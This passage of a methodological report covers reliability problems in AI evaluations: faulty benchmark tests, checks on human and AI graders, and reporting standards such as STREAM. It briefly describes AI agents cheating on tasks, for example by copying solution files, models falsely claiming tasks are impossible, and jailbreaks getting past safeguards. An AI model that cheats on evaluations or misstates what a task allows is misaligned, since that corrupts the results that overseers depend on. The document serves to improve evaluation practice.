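Other choices in the analysis have no single right answer. METR tried curves of different shapes, and some reasonable ones lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on a few research tasks. METR saw no sign that the model had memorised those tasks.

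With the standard curve, crediting a model with more passes can also lower its estimated time horizon. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

METR still thinks that the choice of tasks matters more than any of this, often moving the result by a factor of two in either direction. In a METR (2026) note, one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision.

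### Faulty answer keys and tests

People write answer keys, so a key can be wrong just as a reviewer's opinion about cheating can, even though a program applies the key the same way every time. If a key is wrong, every model that gets the problem right loses the mark.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. An AI model receives a description of a fault or a missing feature and changes the code, and tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. It had paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems, with three people on each, and had dropped those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

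In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that screened set. The audit covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the total, that OpenAI's models had often failed to solve. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. The most common fault was a test that required a particular way of writing the code that the description didn't specify. Other tests checked for features missing from the description.

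OpenAI chose the 138 problems from those that good models kept failing, because tests that reject correct work were most likely to be found there. This is a sensible way to find faulty tests, but a sample chosen this way can't give a rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI's 59.4% does establish a minimum of 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

The other 362 may contain more faults, possibly of the opposite sort. A test that is too lenient will let a model pass, so a search among failures will miss it, as in METR's case. OpenAI also found that leading AI models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores.

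Faults like these distort scores more as models get better. A model that scores 40% fails 300 problems, and the 82 faulty ones can explain at most 27% of its failures. A model that scores 80% fails only 100, and the faulty problems could account for as many as 82 of them. At that level, the score largely reflects the quality of the test. The first reviewers probably missed so many faults partly because a test can look fair until a strong model produces a correct solution that the test's author never thought of.

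OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated that about 30% of its problems were flawed. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which comes from problems that OpenAI picked for their high failure rate.

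Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, even though a problem usually has one correct answer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, written by mathematicians so that a program can check the answers. Epoch reviewed the benchmark and published a corrected version in June 2026, described on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch.

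The 42% refers to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. It doesn't mean that scores were wrong by 42 percentage points, because an error in a problem need not change any model's mark. Mathematical answers can in principle be checked objectively, but few people have the knowledge to check these, and checking one may take them nearly as much work as solving the problem. Errors in a research-level answer key are therefore harder to find than a slip in a spreadsheet, and can go unnoticed until someone with the right knowledge, or a strong enough AI model, works through the problem again.

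### When a shift would change a safety decision

A change in the score affects a decision only if the limit lies between the old and new scores, or if someone treats the size of the change as evidence. In the invented evaluation, the limit was one hour, and the team's ruling on partly correct answers moved the model's score across that limit. The published cases are less clear-cut because METR does not draw a conclusion about a model directly from its time horizon.

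For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, make AI research more than ten times faster or survive without human help. It projected the measured horizon forward at a fast but plausible rate of progress and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It also argued that most reasonable projections stayed under 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger. METR therefore concluded that none of its alternative estimates mattered, including the 5 hours 15 minutes with both changes.

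That conclusion is probably right, but the margin is smaller than it looks. The estimate with both changes is 1.9 times the main one. If the worst case rose in the same proportion, it would be about 26 hours, above the 20-hour ceiling. METR has two good replies. It considered the 14 cases of cheating unambiguous, so a reader has little reason to count them as successes. It also pointed out that agents do worse in messy real situations than in such tests, and make serious mistakes in simple jobs such as keeping a vending machine stocked. Much of the support for the conclusion comes from the second reply, which doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

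METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research without relying on the horizon measurement to reach that conclusion. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Changing the rule for cheating would not have changed the decision, but only because METR had already set the measurement aside. The test is partly meant to catch a sudden jump in ability. Here it produced one number that fitted the trend and another that would have been an enormous jump, and METR needed the other evidence to judge which was closer to the truth.

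A similar ambiguity would be much harder to dismiss if the remaining evidence were also close to a threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a later METR study of how much AI systems were speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a developer set its threshold at exactly twice the earlier rate, a fairly small difference in how people weighed the evidence would determine whether the result crossed it.

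Faulty tests can hide the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer promised extra precautions once a model scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified. If the tests for 82 of the 500 problems reject correct solutions, a model that solved all the other problems could score only 83.6%, unless its code happened to match what the faulty tests required or it had seen the answers in training. The precautions might never take effect, and in a safety test, underrating a model is usually more dangerous than overrating it.

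Before arguing over each disputed run, an evaluator can often find out whether those runs affect the decision by calculating a strict and a generous result, as in the invented example. If both results fall on the same side of the limit, the evaluator can review the disputed runs later. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this would mean counting all 27 flagged runs as failures and then all 27 as successes, which takes a computer a few minutes once the runs are flagged. This check won't reveal cheating that the monitor missed or broken tasks that nobody looked for.

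## How are scripts, labels and grades checked?

A team can check a script by running it again on the saved transcripts, which should produce the same output. Labels and grades are harder to check because another person has to repeat the work and may read the same transcript differently.

### Checking scripts

In a code review, a second programmer reads a script before anyone relies on its results. The reviewer of a one-off script should look hardest at cases its author may not have expected. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven AI graders on 35,508 answers to disguised harmful questions in Chinese. One grader, NeMo Guard, returned 625 verdicts that the scoring program could not turn into a label. The researchers excluded these verdicts and reported how many there were. A script that counted each unreadable verdict as "safe" would have run without an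 error message, and nobody could have spotted the mistake from the final score.

The reviewer can also test the script on a dozen transcripts with known answers, including an empty run and an unusually worded refusal. This takes a few minutes and catches many of the mistakes that are easy to miss when reading code.

Version control is software that keeps every saved version of a file and records who changed it and when. It lets a team find the exact script behind a published figure. If the team has also stored its logs, someone else can repeat the analysis without running an AI model. Anyone can do this with METR's public code and raw results. Data files can change by accident, so Yang and colleagues released a program that counts the records in their files and checks each file's hash, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if any character in them does.

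Changing evaluation software needs a bigger test. In January 2026, METR moved from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To see whether the move alone would change its results, METR tested five models on its old tasks in both systems. The table gives the models' 50% time horizons.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Significant difference in task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
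| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | Yes, higher in Vivaria |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | No |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | Yes, higher in Vivaria |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | No |

The last column comes from a paired test, which compares a model's scores on the same tasks in the two systems, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. The horizons alone would have been misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, although its task scores showed no significant difference. o3's horizon fell by only 17%, but its task scores did differ significantly. Because there are so few long tasks, a strong model's horizon can change a lot by chance.

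METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including the wording of its prompts. It also compared results on individual tasks between Vivaria and Inspect and found a significant difference on three of 170, when chance alone could produce about eight at the usual 5% level. METR examined the tasks with the largest differences in detail and saw no systematic pattern. It then ran three of the models on its new task set in both systems. This time o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

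This is good evidence that the move did not distort the results much. It would not reveal a mistake both systems shared, such as a faulty scoring program for a task, because both would give the same wrong score.

Once a developer withdraws a model, its evaluation also can't be rerun, and anyone who wants to check its score has only the saved logs. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them and partly because the oldest needed large changes to the software that lets them use tools. It ran two of the 14 on the new tasks in the old system, before their developer withdrew them.

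### Labelling the same items twice

Teams usually check human labels in four ways. They begin with calibration, in which everyone labels the same few examples, compares results and rewrites the instructions where people disagreed. Next, in independent double labelling, two people label the same items without seeing each other's answers. Blinding, also used in clinical trials, means hiding anything else that might sway them, such as an AI grader's verdict or the result the team hopes for. Finally, the team adjudicates disagreements by a set procedure, such as a discussion or a third person's decision. The team should keep the original labels, because the adjudicated ones don't show where the two people disagreed.

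Percentage agreement between two graders is hard to interpret, since even people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label the same number of times. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

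Suppose two graders, Ana and Ben, label two batches of 100 responses as harmful or harmless.

| | Both say harmful | Both say harmless | Only Ana says harmful | Only Ben says harmful | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 20 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Second batch | 1 | 95 | 2 | 2 | 96% | 0.31 |

In the first batch, Ana calls 25 responses harmful and Ben calls 30. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, they would both say "harmful" 7.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.30) and both say "harmless" 52.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.70), so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

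In the second batch, each of them calls three responses harmful. Chance agreement is now about 94.2% (0.03² + 0.97²), because both say "harmless" nearly all the time. Their actual agreement, 96%, is only slightly higher, so kappa falls to 0.31. Almost all of the agreement comes from the 95 easy cases, and they agreed on only one of the five responses that at least one of them thought harmful.

Safety evaluators often face the second situation because many of the behaviours they look for are rare. The low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the graders were careless. Suppose two graders each recognise 90% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the responses are harmful, their kappa will be about 0.72. If 2% are harmful, it will be about 0.23, although the graders are equally skilled in both cases.

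Kappa is also unstable when there are few harmful cases. If Ana had labelled one of the responses that only she called harmful as harmless, kappa in the second batch would have risen from 0.31 to 0.39. If Ben had agreed with her that it was harmful, kappa would have risen to 0.56. A team that studies a rare behaviour therefore needs to double-label extra examples of it, and should publish the four counts as well as kappa.

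Accuracy figures for AI graders can hide the same problem. WildGuard, another grader in the Chinese study, matched the reference labels on 82% of answers but caught only 23% of the unsafe ones. About 80% of the answers were safe, so a grader that called everything safe would have been almost as accurate. WildGuard's kappa works out at about 0.26.

### People label first

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, had people check an AI grader that looks for successful jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help its safeguards should block. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the labelling in unusual detail.

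The labellers were five members of FAR.AI's red team, whose job is to attack safeguards. They first labelled 10 shared examples independently, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions. Then they divided 600 responses among themselves, and a second person independently labelled 120 of the responses (20%). Kappa on those 120 was 0.80.

About four in ten of the 600 responses were successful jailbreaks. If the same was true of the 120, a kappa of 0.80 means the labellers disagreed on about 12 of them. With only 120 responses, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. FAR.AI used the second labels only to measure agreement, so where two people disagreed, it kept the first person's label.

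The labellers were not experts in chemistry, biology or the other subjects involved, so FAR.AI wrote the instructions for non-experts. For technical requests, a response counted as a success if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. Someone without a chemistry degree can probably judge that reliably. But agreement between labellers does not show whether the information was correct, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

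The AI grader disagreed with the human label on 84 of the 600 responses. FAR.AI had people label all 84 again, showing them only the request and the response, not the earlier decisions. This changed 18 of the human labels to match the AI grader's. The first labellers had recorded five successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. All five were among the 18 changed labels, so none counted as a success after relabelling.

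The blind second reading is a strength of the design, but FAR.AI used it only where the person and the AI grader disagreed. In those cases, overturning the person's label always gives the AI grader another correct answer. Nobody reread the 516 responses on which the person and the AI grader agreed, where any change would have added an error for the AI grader. If a second reading had overturned 3% of those labels, the AI grader's errors would have risen from 66 to about 81.

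The second reading raised agreement between the AI grader and the human labels from 86% to 89%, and kappa from about 0.71 to 0.77. The kappa of 0.71 is fairer to compare with the 0.80 between people, because both came from a single reading. This suggests that the AI grader was somewhat less reliable than a second person.

### AI graders label first

Yang and colleagues had AI models label the answers in their Chinese benchmark, C-SafeQA, before people checked a sample. They had 37,660 answers from four AI models, far too many for a small team to label twice. Three AI models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, first labelled every answer as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agreed, their label was provisionally accepted, and people inspected a random 20% of these answers. Otherwise, a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the provisional label, and people inspected 40% of the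 answers on which two models had agreed and 80% of those on which all three had disagreed.

Three safety experts labelled each case independently and blind, then compared labels and discussed any disagreement, referring to the relevant policy. Their final label replaced the AI label. Even if the AI models had agreed on every answer, the experts would have had to inspect more than 7,500 of them, so this was a much larger human effort than FAR.AI's. But the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so readers can't tell how consistent their labels were.

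It makes sense to spend the most human time where AI graders disagree, since errors are more likely there. But the method can miss systematic errors that the AI models share, as Yang and colleagues admit. If all three graders give the same wrong label to 1,000 answers, the experts will see about 200 of these and can correct them, but the other 800 will stay wrong in the published data. If the team reports how often the experts overturned a unanimous label in the random 20%, readers could estimate how many such errors remain.

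FAR.AI used 600 human labels to measure how often the AI grader was wrong, but did not change the grader's other verdicts. C-SafeQA's inspections improved the labels themselves. Measuring the error is probably more useful when a result will decide whether a model counts as safe, because the error rate can be applied to answers that nobody has read.

The third label, "disputed", is a sensible way to adjudicate cases that the rules don't settle. Yang and colleagues gave it to 465 answers and left them out of the scores. When an AI grader uses such a label, though, somebody has to decide how to count it. One of the seven graders, Qwen3Guard, caught 45% of unsafe answers if "disputed" counted as safe and 60% if it counted as unsafe. Counting it as unsafe also raised the share of safe answers wrongly flagged from 7% to 15%.

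Some teams give up blinding to save time. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing whether an AI application meets its users' needs, not whether it is safe. Reviewers see an AI grader's suggested label, with the relevant passages highlighted. They have to choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve", which should make them less likely to accept the suggestion without thinking.

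The tool then tests three AI graders against the reviewers' labels and uses only those that reach a set score. The reviewers have already seen an AI grader's suggestion, which may have influenced them and raised the agreement. The default standard is also low, requiring only a macro F1 score above 0.5. This score averages the grader's performance over the possible labels, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer. Tan and colleagues advise teams to set the standard according to the risk and say that several annotators would be better than their current arrangement, and a safety evaluation would need both changes.

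### A seven-step guide

The most complete advice on checking AI graders is in an April 2026 guide by Dubois and colleagues, with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and RAND. Its seven steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, prepare the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results.

The guide follows one example throughout, a cybersecurity test that produced unexpectedly low scores. The researchers who ran it wanted to find out whether something had gone wrong with the test. After preparing the logs, they read some transcripts by hand and noticed refusals, only some of which a keyword search caught. They therefore narrowed the question to how often models refused, and built an AI scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal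 (never attempting it).

Much of the guide's advice on building a scanner makes the scanner's work easier for a person to check. The scanner should explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the messages it relied on, because AI graders sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. They also sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, as happened in the example until the researchers clarified the instructions. If a team replaces the scanner's AI model, it has to validate everything again, since another model may interpret the same rubric differently.

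Validation, the sixth step, means comparing the scanner's labels with trusted labels on a set of transcripts. The guide recommends a set that covers passes, failures, uncertain cases and every category in the rubric. If the scanner only reports what it finds, people must also read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Otherwise the team will learn how many flags were wrong, but not how many cases the scanner missed.

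A set chosen in this way can overstate the share of cases a scanner catches. For example, a scanner flags 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts as cheating. People read 200 flagged transcripts and find real cheating in 190, then read 200 unflagged ones and find it in 10. In this set, the scanner caught 190 of 200 cases, or 95%. But the flagged sample represents 1,000 transcripts and the unflagged sample represents 9,000, so across the full data the scanner probably caught about 950 cases and missed about 450, which means it caught about 68%. To estimate this share correctly, the team has to weight its counts by how much of the full data each sample represents.

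FAR.AI's figures carry this risk. The AI grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks among the 600 responses, but Timm and colleagues had sampled 400 of the 600 so that the grader had scored about half of them as successes. Of the 206 it had scored as failures, 58, or 28%, were successes according to the final human labels. If the grader scored a larger share of the full data as failures, as it may well have, its overall miss rate would be higher than 23.6%.

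For subjective labels, the guide recommends several raters who don't know the scanner's output or the result the researchers hope for. Researchers who validate their own scanners should at least shuffle the transcripts. To combine the ratings, a team can take a majority vote, use the Delphi method (in which people revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's), or fit a statistical model that estimates each rater's bias. To measure agreement among more than two raters, the guide recommends statistics related to Cohen's kappa, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

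In the guide's example, the researcher labelled the validation set alone because, Dubois and colleagues explain, classifying refusals is "relatively objective". This is a good reason when the question is whether a model refused, on which the scanner scored an almost perfect F1 of 0.998. It is a weaker reason for the four categories, where the scanner agreed with the researcher on 99.0% of 400 transcripts.

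When the researchers reviewed these results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They decided this was an indirect refusal and changed the definition. A second person might have called it an honest mistake about the task, so the category involved more judgement than a reader would infer from the 99%.

The researchers then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. This can confirm that the new wording works on the cases that inspired it, but estimating its accuracy fairly would require fresh transcripts. The guide warns elsewhere against fitting a rubric too closely to particular cases. It also lists the right size for a validation set as an open question.

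### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

Once a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the rate that the grader reports. It needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of all other cases that it leaves alone. The corrected rate is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

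Suppose an AI grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of runs as cheating. The true rate of cheating is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 runs, about 67 contain cheating, and the grader flags 53 of those. It also wrongly flags 47 of the 933 honest runs, for a total of 100 flagged runs. Nearly half of the flagged runs are therefore honest, even though the grader classifies 95% of honest runs correctly.

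With these error rates, false alarms and missed cases balance when the true rate is 20%. The grader overestimates the rate of behaviour that is rarer than that and underestimates the rate of behaviour that is more common, so the correction can lower or raise the measured rate.

When the behaviour is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the team estimated specificity from 300 honest runs, and the grader wrongly flagged 15 of them, or 5%. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The corrected rate of cheating would then lie between about 3% and 9%, even if the sensitivity of 0.80 were exactly right. If the grader had flagged only 4% of runs, the formula would give a negative number, meaning that false alarms alone could explain all the flags.

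A team can avoid most of this uncertainty by having people read every flagged run, as CAISI's staff did in their search for cheating. In the example, they would read 100 runs and confirm 53. Dividing 53 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives about 67 again, and the estimate no longer depends on the specificity. This works well for rare behaviour, where there are few flags to read, but it still requires a good estimate of how many cases the grader misses.

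The formula is also accurate only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on new material as on the validation set. FAR.AI's results give some reason to doubt that it does. Its AI grader missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, so a single correction would be wrong for both. The grader agreed with people at least 98% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the final human labels for those two models contained no successes, so this agreement does not show whether the grader would have recognised one.

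Errors like these matter most near a threshold. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. With a grader that misses 23.6% of successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 76% on average. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low, and Timm and colleagues say there may be more than they report. A model with a count of zero may still have universal jailbreaks, but the undercount does not change the paper's conclusion that two of the four main models had serious weaknesses.

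### What agreement cannot show

High agreement means that graders apply a standard consistently. They may all be applying it wrongly, or the standard may be a poor one.

The seven AI graders in the Chinese study shared a blind spot of this kind. Some of the prompts involved acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a hidden phrase. Each grader caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe acrostics that models wrote. A team that used two of these graders to check each other would have seen them agree that nearly all the acrostics were safe. Yang and colleagues detected the failure only because their reference labels came from other AI models and from people.

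In another case from the study, a user asked a model to translate a French sentence claiming that smoking was one of life's pleasures and that talk of its dangers only caused panic. The model translated it accurately and added no warning. The benchmark's policy treats a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful, so the reference label was "unsafe". One AI grader agreed and another called the answer safe. Even if three experts following the policy all agreed on the label, a reader could still reasonably think that the model had done nothing wrong.

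More detailed rules tend to produce more agreement. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI grader a separate rubric for every prompt in a safety benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent. The grader agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 236 responses, compared with 87.3% when it had only a general instruction. Different AI graders using the rubrics also agreed closely with one another (kappa = 0.864).

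Some of that last agreement is bound to come from the shared rubric, since graders that follow it will tend to miss the same harms. The same AI model also wrote the rubrics and served as the main grader. But Li and colleagues had experts review 252 of the rubrics, and the experts accepted 251. The improvement also held for two other AI graders. The comparison with human labels is better evidence than the kappa, if those labels are sound.

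Validating an AI grader against human labels can't show that the grader is better than those labels. If the labels are wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect grader would match them only 90% of the time and would look worse than a grader that had learned to copy the human mistakes. A team that adjusts its rubric until the grader agrees with the labels will move the grader towards those mistakes. This risk is greatest in specialist subjects.

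Having real experts relabel even a small sample would show how far the original labels can be trusted. The team can also plant cases whose answer it already knows, for example by telling an agent to copy a solution file and checking whether the graders notice. Dubois and colleagues suggest synthetic examples for categories that are rare or missing in the real data. The correct label for a planted case doesn't depend on any grader's opinion, but planted cases can test only for the kinds of cheating the team has already thought of.

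## What must evaluators write down?

Evaluators have few binding duties to record their manual steps. Most guidance is voluntary or still in draft, and the most detailed rules on grading apply only to chemical and biological tests. Those rules cover graders and rubrics well but barely cover the person who decides that a run does not count.

### STREAM's rules on grading

STREAM is a proposed standard for what a model report should contain about tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point on a criterion if it gives the minimum information and a full point if it also gives the rest. Seven of the criteria deal with answer keys and grading.

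| Subject | Minimum (half a point) | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | How its authors developed it, and their qualifications and affiliation | Any quality checks, and how the team handled questions with ambiguous answers |
| Human graders | Their qualifications and affiliation | Their number, and how the team recruited them |
| Human grading | What the instructions and rubric contained, and whether grading was blind | How many people graded each answer independently, and how they settled disagreements |
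| Agreement between human graders | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic is suitable |
| AI grader | Which model it was | Any fine-tuning or other changes to it |
| AI grading | The rubric, the instructions and how the grader judged answers | An example prompt, and whether the team combined several grades |
| Validation of the AI grader | Whether the team compared it with experts, with another AI grader or with nothing | A statistic for the agreement, and whether the comparison covered all the answers |

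A developer that uses a public benchmark unchanged can meet the minimum for the answer key by naming the benchmark and its designers' institution. For everything else, only information in the model report counts. For example, a developer gets no credit for human scores published in a benchmark's original paper unless its report includes them.

The minimum requirement for reporting agreement between graders is weak. A report can meet it by stating that agreement was high, which could be said of the two graders in the previous section's example, who agreed on 96% of responses but had a kappa of only 0.31. The full-credit version is much better, although McCaslin and colleagues accept Spearman's correlation as one of the statistics, and it can also mislead because it measures only whether two graders put the answers in the same order. An AI grader that gave every answer ten points more than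 the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, but could still push a model's score over a threshold.

A team that did not validate its AI grader can still earn STREAM's full point for validation by briefly explaining why. It would then score the same as the team in STREAM's invented example, which had three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 answers. This makes sense because STREAM rewards openness, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess only the reporting. A badly designed evaluation can earn full marks if the developer describes it honestly, so a high STREAM score is not a sign that a model is safe.

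In another of the invented examples, three people graded each answer without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written it, spending an average of eight minutes per question. They gave different scores on 23% of the questions. They discussed each disagreement for 15 minutes, then reached a consensus or dropped the question, and excluded 7% of responses in total. If the model got 80% of the remaining answers right, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 74%, if every excluded answer was wrong, to about 81%, if every one was right. Readers need the 7% figure to calculate this range, but STREAM's rules on human grading do not require a report to give it.

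STREAM's summary checklist has no question about excluded runs. This omission matters a great deal when an agent works through long tasks, as METR's 14 cheating runs showed, though it may matter little when a model answers written questions once each. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to cybersecurity and other subjects, but an extension to agents would need a new criterion for exclusions.

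Other criteria cover judgements about risk. Developers should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. They should also describe what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

### Three model reports scored against STREAM

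*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM, which all three had co-written, to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies released these reports between April and June 2025, and STREAM appeared that August, so the study measured what developers already did, not whether they complied with STREAM.

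For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. The team sent its findings to each company's safety staff and considered their objections before finishing. This is a good procedure for judgement-based work, although the paper's text doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed before the meeting.

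The number of applicable criteria varied by test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also took the best result for each criterion from any test in any of the reports. Together, the three developers had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. Most of the missing information was therefore something that at least one competitor had found it possible to publish. (The 23 appear to be STREAM's first five categories, without the five criteria on interpreting results, although the paper also names one of those five as unmet.)

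No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the specific evidence that would have led the developer to a different conclusion about risk. The last gap affects the fourth kind of manual step, the judgement about risk. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how results from several tests would together indicate a higher or lower level of risk. They accepted that developers might have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and asked for an indicative set of results rather than a binding commitment.

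One of their cases shows how an unexplained scoring choice can mislead readers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model must select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers of its report could not have known that the easier version might be hiding an improvement. The omission is understandable because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method at the time.

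Three reports are too few to represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed. Other companies had published too little to compare, or nothing at all, so typical reporting in spring 2025 was probably worse than these figures suggest. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

### What the other texts add

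*Evaluation Cards* is a much larger survey, but it has less to do with grading. It is a public system that collects published results and shows readers what information is missing. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, usually the output length limit or the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

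The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the software looks for, but this figure is hard to interpret. The software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the typical benchmark probably lacks one. Some of the missing information may exist in places that the software did not search.

The system leaves out most decisions evaluators make during their work, such as changes after a pilot run. Its designers didn't want to ask for information that nobody publishes, because earlier forms that did so had gone largely unused. They expect other records to cover these decisions, such as a preregistration, which is a plan researchers write before they collect any data. The system's field for a link to a preregistration was empty for every benchmark.

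OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators is the most useful text on excluded results. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the disqualified successes, their effect on the score, and how many samples were compromised by refusals. It also recommends reviewing samples for cheating, refusals and similar problems in every assessment. However, the playbook does not cover the reviewers' qualifications or how often they agree. An evaluator could report that human reviewers disqualified 14 runs without saying whether one person or five had read them.

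The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes, covers the records that support an evaluation report. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes it as the network's first guidance of this kind. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model under test and any AI grader, and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. When they find a fault, they should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record any fix. They should also validate AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide covers only automated evaluations and does not address how to interpret results.

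Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators disclose the rubric that human graders used, or the prompt and model version of an AI grader, and how much people audited automated scores. It says evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer. ISED gives the example of an AI grader that systematically misclassifies refusals. A reader who knows how many outputs people spot-checked can judge how serious such an error might be.

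The table compares what four of these texts tell evaluators to do. A dash means that the text has no such requirement or recommendation.

| Information | STREAM | OpenAI | NAAIMES | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders' qualifications | Yes | — | — | — |
| Number of graders | For full credit | — | — | — |
| Rubric or scoring rules | Yes | Scoring method, when comparing models | Scoring settings | Yes |
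| Agreement between human graders | Yes, with a statistic for full credit | — | — | — |
| How graders settled disagreements | For full credit | — | — | — |
| AI grader's model and prompt | Model, with an example prompt for full credit | — | Grader's logs and settings | Yes |
| Validation of the AI grader | Whether the team did it | — | Evaluators should do it | Extent of human auditing |
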